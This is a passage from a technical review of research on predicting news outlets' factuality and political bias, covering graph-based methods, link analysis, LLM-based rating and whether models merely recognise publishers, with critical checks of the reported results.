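|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 59.91 | 67.25 | 63.27 | 84.77 |
| Node2Vec | 60.60 | 59.70 | 67.64 | 75.70 |
| GCN | 72.23 | 53.76 | 52.62 | 77.81 |
| GraphSAGE | 86.04 | 56.22 | 52.18 | 88.50 |
| Graph methods plus other evidence | 87.20 | 69.61 | 72.44 | 91.93 |

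### Why the GraphSAGE scores are hard to interpret

GraphSAGE was excellent at factuality on one dataset and at bias on the other, but mediocre at the remaining two tasks. Shukla and colleagues suggest that missing data held the neural networks back, because Alexa had bounce rates (the share of visitors who leave after one page) and visit times for only about a third of the sites. This does not explain the pattern well, since GraphSAGE scored 86.04 for factuality and 52.18 for bias on the 2018 graph, which had the same gaps for both tasks.

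Some test labels may also have influenced the training. GraphSAGE learned its embeddings from rated outlets, and a separate SVM then learned to predict ratings from those embeddings. The researchers tested the SVM with five-fold cross-validation, but they don't state whether they retrained GraphSAGE for each fold without that fold's labels. If they trained it only once, the embeddings of many test outlets would already have reflected their correct ratings, and the scores would be too high.

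*MGM* (Manzoor, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Nakov co-authored, makes the question more pressing. It reports results for plain GraphSAGE on the public version of the graphs. For factuality, GraphSAGE scored 41.77 on the 2018 dataset, compared with 86.04 in the 2022 paper, and 42.68 on the 2020 dataset, compared with 56.22. For bias on the 2020 dataset, it scored 39.35, compared with 88.50. The gap is by far the largest on the two tasks where GraphSAGE had done best in the 2022 paper.

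Manzoor and colleagues did not replicate the earlier setup exactly. They used two layers instead of four, predicted the ratings directly with GraphSAGE instead of passing its embeddings to an SVM, and had fewer links in their 2018 graph. They note that the earlier work also used text from articles and social media, but the earlier GraphSAGE scores did not include that text. The gaps of 44 and 49 points seem too large for these differences to explain, though neither paper tests the cause.

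Node2Vec gives a safer estimate of what the audience graph contributes, because it learns its embeddings without using the ratings. Its scores are close to those of the articles alone, slightly higher for factuality on the 2018 dataset (60.60 against 58.02) and slightly lower on the 2020 dataset (59.70 against 61.46). Audience overlap between outlets therefore appears to be about as informative as the text of their articles.

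Alexa closed the service in May 2022, so nobody can add new outlets to this graph or update the old ones. Shukla and colleagues suggested Semrush, Ahrefs or Similarweb as replacements but did not test them.

### 2024: similar sites elsewhere in the graph

Manzoor and colleagues reused the old graph and tried to fix two of its weaknesses. Only 859 of the 67,350 sites in their 2020 version had ratings, and the graph consisted of 44 separate pieces with no links between them. A neural network that learns only from neighbours can't carry information from one piece to another. Their system, MediaGraphMind (MGM), therefore also looks for rated sites anywhere in the graph whose embeddings resemble those of the site in question:

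$$P(\text{rating})=\eta\,P_{\text{neighbours}}+(1-\eta)\,P_{\text{similar sites}}$$

The weight $\eta$ was between 0.6 and 1. On the 2020 dataset, MGM raised the macro-F1 of the strongest plain network from 51.42 to 54.50 for factuality and from 48.48 to 52.41 for bias.

Combining MGM with language models produced much higher scores, 79.72 for factuality and 93.08 for bias. The researchers could collect articles and Wikipedia text for only 472 of the 859 outlets, and used MGM's predictions for the rest. When they left the missing outlets blank, BERT scored 38.27 on factuality using articles. Filling in the predictions raised this to 76.18, although the graph model alone had scored only 54.50. The researchers list separate training and test splits for the graph and text models but do not say whether they match. If the graph model was trained on outlets in the final test set, that could explain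 part of the increase.

### Links instead of readers

A group at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland replaced audience data with something anyone can collect, the links between news sites. Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, extracted the links from 103 million articles and built a graph of 17,057 English-language sites. They gave known reliable sites a reward $r$ of 1, known unreliable ones −1 and all others 0. In one of their best methods, a site's reliability, $\rho(s)$, depends on which sites link to it:

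$$\rho(s)=r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s',s)\,\rho(s')$$

$P(s',s)$ is the share of site $s'$'s links that lead to $s$, and $\gamma$ reduces the influence of distant sites. If 10% of a reliable site's links and 30% of an unreliable site's links lead to an unrated site, then with $\gamma=0.2$, and counting only these direct links, the unrated site scores 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.04. Any site that scores zero or below counts as unreliable, including a reliable new site that no other site links to yet.

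Burdisso and colleagues state that they withheld the test labels in each round of cross-validation. They compared their system with the older ones on 400 outlets from the 2018 dataset, merging "mixed" with "low" to leave two classes. Their best method reached a macro-F1 of 72.81, against 67.87 for the 2018 system and 65.24 for the 2020 system. Using the sites an outlet links to, instead of those that link to it, gave only 61.52. Calling an outlet reliable only when the best link method and the 2018 system agreed raised the score to 77.47, so links complement the evidence the 2018 system used.

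Of the 1,066 outlets, only those 400 were in the link graph. They included 294 of the 542 outlets with high factuality but only 21 of the 256 with low factuality, so the method missed most of the outlets that a reader would most need a warning about. The older systems have a different coverage problem, because restrictions on access to Twitter, Facebook and other platforms prevented the researchers from collecting features from them for new outlets.

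They also compared their scores with NewsGuard's for 85 outlets. The rank correlation was 0.80, the figure in the paper's abstract, but the system had already received labels for those outlets. Without those labels, the same method reached 0.67.

### The CheckThat! 2023 competition

In 2023, the CheckThat! lab, a set of research competitions that Nakov helped organise, included one task on predicting outlets' factuality and another on predicting their political bias. Teams in each task used the same test set, which made their results easier to compare. *Mapping the Media Landscape* (Sánchez-Cortés, Burdisso and colleagues, 2024) describes both tasks. In the factuality task, one of the top three teams translated articles into Spanish and back to create more training examples for the rarer classes.

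The bias task took its labels for 1,023 outlets from AllSides, a US site that rates political leaning, instead of from MBFC. Teams trained their systems on 817 outlets, tuned them on 104 and predicted left, centre or right for the remaining 102. A simple baseline using short word sequences had an MAE of 0.902. The best team, which included Nakov, reached 0.320 with an ensemble based on word frequencies, while another team's language model scored 0.549.

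Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues later applied the link method to this test set and reported an MAE of 0.214 and an accuracy of 0.786. They almost certainly scored only the outlets in their graph, while the competing teams had to rate all 102, so the results are probably not comparable. No number of correct answers out of 102 gives an accuracy of 0.786, but 33 out of 42 does, and all the accuracies and errors they report for their four methods fit 42 outlets. That would be about 41% of the test set, close to the share of rated outlets that the link graph had covered before. With 42 outlets, the best link method would have made nine mistakes, each off by one step.

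The same paper reports a macro-F1 of 87.99 for factuality and 77.77 for bias on MBFC labels. The factuality test left out "mixed" outlets and the bias test left out "centre" outlets, so both were much easier than the three-way tasks.

### Telegram chats and the wider web

Links shared on social media can also serve as a proxy for shared readers. Keßler and colleagues studied 24,658 English-language chats on Telegram and connected two outlets when the same chats shared both more often than their popularity would predict. They divided the combined ratings from Lin and colleagues into three classes: unreliable, questionable and reliable. A neural network using only article text was right 55% of the time, compared with 63% for GraphSAGE, which also used the connections between outlets.

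The accuracies were 47% and 53% using only how links spread, without any text. Always answering "questionable" would have been right for 45% of the test outlets. GraphSAGE found only 42 of the 171 unreliable outlets without text, compared with 101 with it. Averaging the neighbours' ratings gave 38%, barely above the 36% from random guessing, so the connections were useful mainly when combined with other evidence.

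The largest of these graphs cover much of the public web. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a data-mining conference in August 2026, built monthly graphs, each with 45 to 51 million sites and over a billion links. It predicted the same combined ratings, this time as a continuous score from 0 to 1. Always guessing the mean score gave an average error of 0.167. For December 2024, links alone brought it down to 0.128, text alone to 0.118, and both together to 0.111. Averaging the data over several months lowered it to 0.107.

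Kondrup and colleagues present this as a drop from 0.162, the error of a language model that saw only each site's name. Compared with their own text model, which is a fairer baseline, links and history reduced the error by about 9%. A graph of this size also covers far more outlets than one built from a crawl of news sites. However, the researchers discard sites with fewer than three links by default, which would exclude some new and obscure outlets.

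## Asking language models to judge outlets

The systems described so far all needed researchers to collect data on each outlet, such as its articles, its followers' profiles or the links to it. A large language model has already processed a great deal of text about news outlets during training, so researchers can ask it about one directly. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, including Nakov, tried this with a January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025).

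### From 34 questions to a rating

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 only an outlet's web domain, such as foxnews.com, and asked it 18 questions they had written. Seven were about whether the outlet favoured a particular politician or nationality, such as Trump, Putin or Palestinians, five were about its stance on Ukraine, climate change, gun control, immigration and abortion, and six were about its credibility. They sent each question separately, so that one answer could not influence the next, and asked for a reason each time. GPT-3.5 described Fox News as "pro-Trump" and "skeptical" on climate change, and answered that several organisations had fact-checked the outlet with unfavourable results.

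Another 16 questions covered policy areas that MBFC considers when it judges an outlet's politics, from abortion to voter ID. Each came with MBFC's definitions of the left-wing and right-wing positions. The instructions included the sentence "Consider your training data as evidence." For Fox News, GPT-3.5 answered "right" to all 16 questions.

The researchers then joined an outlet's answers into one text and trained a second, smaller model to predict MBFC's rating from it. For factuality, which used only the 18 handwritten questions, an SVM worked best. It represented each text by its words, and in the basic form of the method a word $w$ has the weight

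$$\text{weight}(w)=\text{count}(w)\times\log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

where $N$ is the number of outlets and $n_w$ the number whose answers contain the word. A word that appears for every outlet gets a weight of zero. If "conspiracy" appeared for 100 of the roughly 3,350 training outlets, each use would count for about 3.5. For bias on a three-point scale, the best model was BERT, trained on the answers about the 16 policy areas.

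Those 16 answers provide less independent evidence than 16 separate judgments would. For Fox News, 14 of the 16 reasons include the words "known for its conservative and right-leaning perspective", even the one about military spending. GPT-3.5 seems to have inferred the outlet's position on each issue from its general reputation, whereas a human reviewer should assess the positions first and use them to judge the outlet's overall leaning.

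### What the scores show

The researchers trained on 80% of the outlets and tested on the rest. These are the main accuracies:

| Method | Factuality | Three-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 57.1% | 42.7% |
| GPT-3.5, outlet's name only | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| LLaMA 3 70B, outlet's name only | 56.5% | 87.4% |
| LLaMA 3 70B, name and five articles | 68.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-3.5's answers, rated by an SVM | 80.6% | 91.1% |
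| GPT-3.5's answers, rated by BERT | 78.2% | 93.5% |

The SVM correctly rated the factuality of 676 of 839 test outlets. Its mean absolute error of 0.206 implies that it confused "low" with "high" in only about ten of its 163 errors.

Given only an outlet's name, none of the five models tested beat the majority baseline for factuality, although the best, Meta's LLaMA 3 70B, did very well on bias. The poor factuality results may be partly due to the models having different thresholds for each rating than MBFC. When GPT-3.5 rated an outlet "high", it matched MBFC 93% of the time, but it gave that rating to only 53% of the outlets that MBFC rates "high". A second classifier trained on thousands of MBFC ratings can learn MBFC's thresholds. Mujahid and colleagues credit their prompts for the improvement, but they did not train a classifier on the name-only answers, so the study can't show how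 much of the improvement came from the prompts and how much from the training.

Articles helped less than they appear to in the table. The scores for each class are consistent with a test on 100 outlets spread almost evenly over the three ratings, a different mix from the main test set. If the name-only results were reweighted to that mix, LLaMA 3 70B would score about 61% on factuality and about 85% on bias. By that comparison, the articles raised its factuality score by about seven points and lowered its bias score by ten. This could happen if the model relies on an outlet's reputation, which usually reveals more about the outlet's politics than a single article does.

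The best scores are higher than those of the 2022 graph system (74.27% for factuality and 92.08% for bias), but the studies used different outlets. Mujahid and colleagues had 4,192 outlets with factuality ratings and 2,142 with three-point bias ratings, compared with 864 in the 2020 dataset. Their majority baselines were higher, at 57.1% against about 52% for factuality and 42.7% against about 40% for bias. Relative to those baselines, the lead in factuality shrinks from six points to about two, and the lead in bias disappears. The 93.5% accuracy for bias is the best of eight results on a single set of test outlets, and it excludes centre-left and centre-right outlets. The best accuracy on a five-point scale that included them was 70.0%.

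The models made more errors on less popular outlets, as measured by Alexa's traffic rank, and on outlets outside the United States. The researchers attribute this to the models having been trained on more text about popular and American outlets, which are probably the ones readers need least help judging.

### Recognising the publisher

A system that does best on famous outlets may be recognising them instead of judging them. Nakov had already encountered this problem with single articles. For *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets. They took their labels from AllSides, which rates individual articles as left, centre or right, so they did not need distant supervision. But only 1,080 articles, or 3.11%, had a different label from their outlet, so a model could get nearly every label right by identifying the publisher.

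BERT identified the publisher of 80.1% of articles, even though the researchers had removed author and outlet names from the text. They then tested its predictions of political bias on 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. BERT was right 79.8% of the time when its training data included other articles from those outlets, but only 36.8% of the time when it did not. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 41.7% of the time.

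Baly and colleagues tried two remedies. Adversarial adaptation adds a second classifier that tries to name the publisher from BERT's representation of the article. Training then minimises

$$L=L_{\text{politics}}-\lambda L_{\text{publisher}}$$

where each $L$ measures a classifier's error. The minus sign rewards BERT for representations that make the publisher hard to identify, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. The best value was 0.7, and accuracy on unseen outlets rose to 46.2%.

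Triplet loss instead compares three articles on the same topic: an anchor $a$, an article $p$ with the same politics from a different outlet, and an article $n$ with different politics from the anchor's own outlet. The loss is

$$L=\max\big(D(a,p)-D(a,n)+\epsilon,\ 0\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two representations. Suppose the politically similar article is 5 units away, the one from the same outlet is 3 units away, and the margin $\epsilon$ is 1. The loss is 3, and it reaches zero only when the politically similar article is closer by at least 1. This raised accuracy to 51.4%.

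The method depends on a small number of articles, the 1,080 whose political label differs from their outlet's usual one. Two articles from the same outlet can have different labels only if at least one of them is one of these exceptions, so each of the 35,017 triplets must contain at least one. An outlet whose articles all have the same label can't supply an anchor.

Information about the outlet was still more useful than the text. A classifier given only the self-descriptions of the outlet's Twitter followers reached 62.7%, and adding the triplet-trained BERT raised this to 72.0%. Background information about a publisher therefore helps with new outlets, unlike memorising the style of particular publishers.

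### Have the models already seen the ratings?

Testing on unseen outlets solves this problem for a classifier trained from scratch, but only partly solves it for Mujahid and colleagues. Although they kept the test outlets' ratings out of their second classifier's training data, GPT-3.5 may have been trained on those ratings, because MBFC publishes them and its reasons on open web pages. If GPT-3.5's remark about failed fact-checks came from MBFC's page on Fox News, the classifier was partly recovering a published rating. Mujahid and colleagues did not test for this.

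The name-only results are evidence against simple recall, because a model that could recite MBFC's factuality ratings would have scored far above 56.5%. Detailed questions might still draw out information that a direct request does not. The high scores for bias are weak evidence either way, since Wikipedia and many news stories also describe Fox News as conservative. Mistral 7B and LLaMA 2 7B were trained separately, yet they have the same precision and the same recall for right-leaning outlets to three decimal places, which may indicate a mistake in the data.

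*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) provides better evidence that models recognise outlets and rely on their reputations. Liao and Cao made screenshots of six neutral articles, changed only the masthead, and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, whether this was a credible news source. If only the answers "yes" and "no" are considered, the model's scores correspond to a probability of "yes" above 99% for *The New York Times* and about 1% for the *National Enquirer*. The scores followed MBFC's ratings closely, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but with only eight outlets the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.

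When the researchers also varied how well sourced the articles were, the masthead affected the score about 1.8 times as much as the content. This is partly to be expected, because the question was about the source, not the article. The model rated the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of MBFC's order, so it had not simply copied MBFC.

These results show that a model can associate an outlet's name with a reputation, but they don't show that the reputation came from MBFC. A better test would use outlets on which human raters disagree. For example, MBFC scores Common Dreams far higher than professional fact-checkers do. If a model's ratings matched MBFC's on many such outlets, the model would probably have learned from MBFC's pages. None of the studies discussed here included that test.

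### How well models agree with experts

Groups outside Nakov's have mostly found moderate agreement between language models' ratings and those of human experts. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, measured a rank correlation of 0.54 between ChatGPT's ratings and the experts'. Their 2025 version tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and found a correlation of about 0.50. The models' ratings correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.79, but this is weak evidence that they are right, since the models learned from much of the same text. Larger models more often declined to rate little-known outlets, while smaller ones made more errors.

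Extreme cases are easier for language models to judge. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. On the 977 outlets that MBFC had also rated, the models agreed with more than 90% of its "high" and "low" credibility ratings. They could answer only reliable or unreliable, and of the outlets MBFC rated "medium", GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable while Gemini 1.5 Flash split almost evenly.

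Among outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable, all three models also wrongly flagged right-leaning ones as unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Right-leaning sites are overrepresented among the unreliable outlets in MBFC's database, so a classifier trained on its ratings could make the same mistake by learning to treat a right-leaning slant as a sign of unreliability. The error would have little effect on overall accuracy, because reliable right-leaning outlets would make up a small part of the test set.

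A model that can rate a source does not necessarily use the rating. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as Haiti's pupil-teacher ratio in 1984. They then told each model that a named news source had given a particular figure, often a false one, and measured how much its answer changed. The size of the change correlated only weakly with the source's reliability (0.03) and popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models did no better at taking reliability into account.

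When the researchers asked the models to rate each source first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the combined expert scores from Lin and colleagues. The models then changed their answers more for sources they had rated highly. Nakov wanted readers to treat an outlet's rating as a prior, and these models seem to do so only when prompted to rate the source first.

GPT-4o did poorly on factuality in *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026), another paper that Nakov co-wrote. Given an outlet's name and summaries of five articles, it reached up to 79% accuracy for bias on a three-point scale but at most 43% for factuality, where always answering "high" would have scored 59%. (The paper's table appears to have swapped its accuracy and macro-F1 columns, and these figures correct for that.) On a new set of outlets with five-point scales, bias accuracy fell from 43% to 12% when the researchers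 added labelled examples to the prompt. The scores imply that GPT-4o then gave every outlet the same label, which suggests a fault in the prompt or the processing.

### Rating outlets with their names hidden

The most direct way to rule out recognition is to withhold the outlet's identity. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, gave the model Llama 3.3 70B only the text of an outlet's articles. It checked each article against Google search results and judged whether it was biased, whether it was propaganda and whether its headline was honest. Newer articles counted for more:

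$$\text{weight}=\frac{1}{\text{year of newest article}-\text{year of this article}+1}$$

If an outlet's newest article is from 2026, its articles from that year have a weight of 1, those from 2025 a weight of 1/2 and those from 2024 a weight of 1/3. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, used the weighted shares to predict whether MBFC rated the outlet's credibility as low, medium or high.

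The researchers tested the system on 60 outlets using articles published after Llama's release. Half of the outlets were also new, and Llama could not identify any of the 60 from their texts. The system rated 55 of them (92%) correctly. GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these studies, reached 55.7% when it had to rely on its own knowledge.

This is good evidence that a program can rate an outlet it doesn't recognise, though the comparison favours the new system. Its decision tree was trained on about 240 outlets with MBFC ratings, while GPT-5.5 was given no examples to show where MBFC sets the boundaries between ratings. With 60 outlets, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 96%. Google results might also include other people's verdicts on an article or its publisher, in which case the system's ratings would still depend partly on reputation.

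Eldifrawi and colleagues also adapted the method of Mujahid and colleagues to their own set of outlets. The adapted method predicted factuality on a five-level scale with 84.9% accuracy, but most of its errors were on the 30 new sites. Eldifrawi and colleagues' own article-based method reached 95%. The question-and-answer approach therefore seems to depend heavily on what the language model learned about outlets in training, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant for outlets nobody has rated.

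The article-based system showed the opposite weakness with Fox News. The dataset contained only one of the outlet's articles, which was neutral and accurate, so the system rated Fox News highly credible, while MBFC rates it low. In the researchers' error analysis, no outlet with eight or more articles received a wrong rating. Yet a sample that small would usually miss the two or three false stories that can earn an outlet a "mixed" rating. The system probably succeeds because low-rated outlets differ from the others in much more than an occasional false story. The most important feature was the share of factual articles, followed by the share free of propaganda.

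### Outlets in other languages

Most of these tests used English-language outlets. SAFARI, a 2024 study by Dilshod Azizov, Nakov and colleagues, built a collection of news in several languages for predicting factuality and bias. According to *HierBias* (2026), SAFARI showed that multilingual language models can apply what they learn about bias in one language to another. Ratings of English-language outlets could then help models judge outlets in languages where few have been rated.

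Such transfer doesn't improve the left-to-right scale's poor fit to other countries, which Nakov had already acknowledged. The policy definitions that Mujahid and colleagues took from MBFC refer to the Second Amendment, the Affordable Care Act and Planned Parenthood. Many outlets outside the United States have no position on these, and the prompt instructs the model to answer "unknown" when it cannot determine one.
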